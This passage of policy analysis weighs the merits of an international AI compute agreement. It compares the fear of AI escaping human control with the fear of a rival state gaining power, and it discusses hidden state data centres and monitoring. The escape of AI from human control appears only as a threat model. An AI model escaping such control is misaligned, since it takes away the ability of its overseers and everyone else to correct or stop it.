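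Which case is stronger depends partly on which danger people have in mind. If the main danger is that AI escapes human control, every large run adds risk for everyone, and one secret project is probably less dangerous than a dozen open ones. If it is that a rival gains power over others, what matters is who is ahead, and an agreement that restrains only one side could be worse than none. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI may therefore accept an agreement that is much easier to evade than someone who mainly fears a rival would, even if they agree on how much compute a state can hide.

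The comparison can also change over time. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state data centres probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they saw what AI could do. Waiting for better monitoring would give governments more time to build them. Signing early would limit the number of hidden chips, but the margin would still shrink as training methods improved. The draft acknowledges that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.
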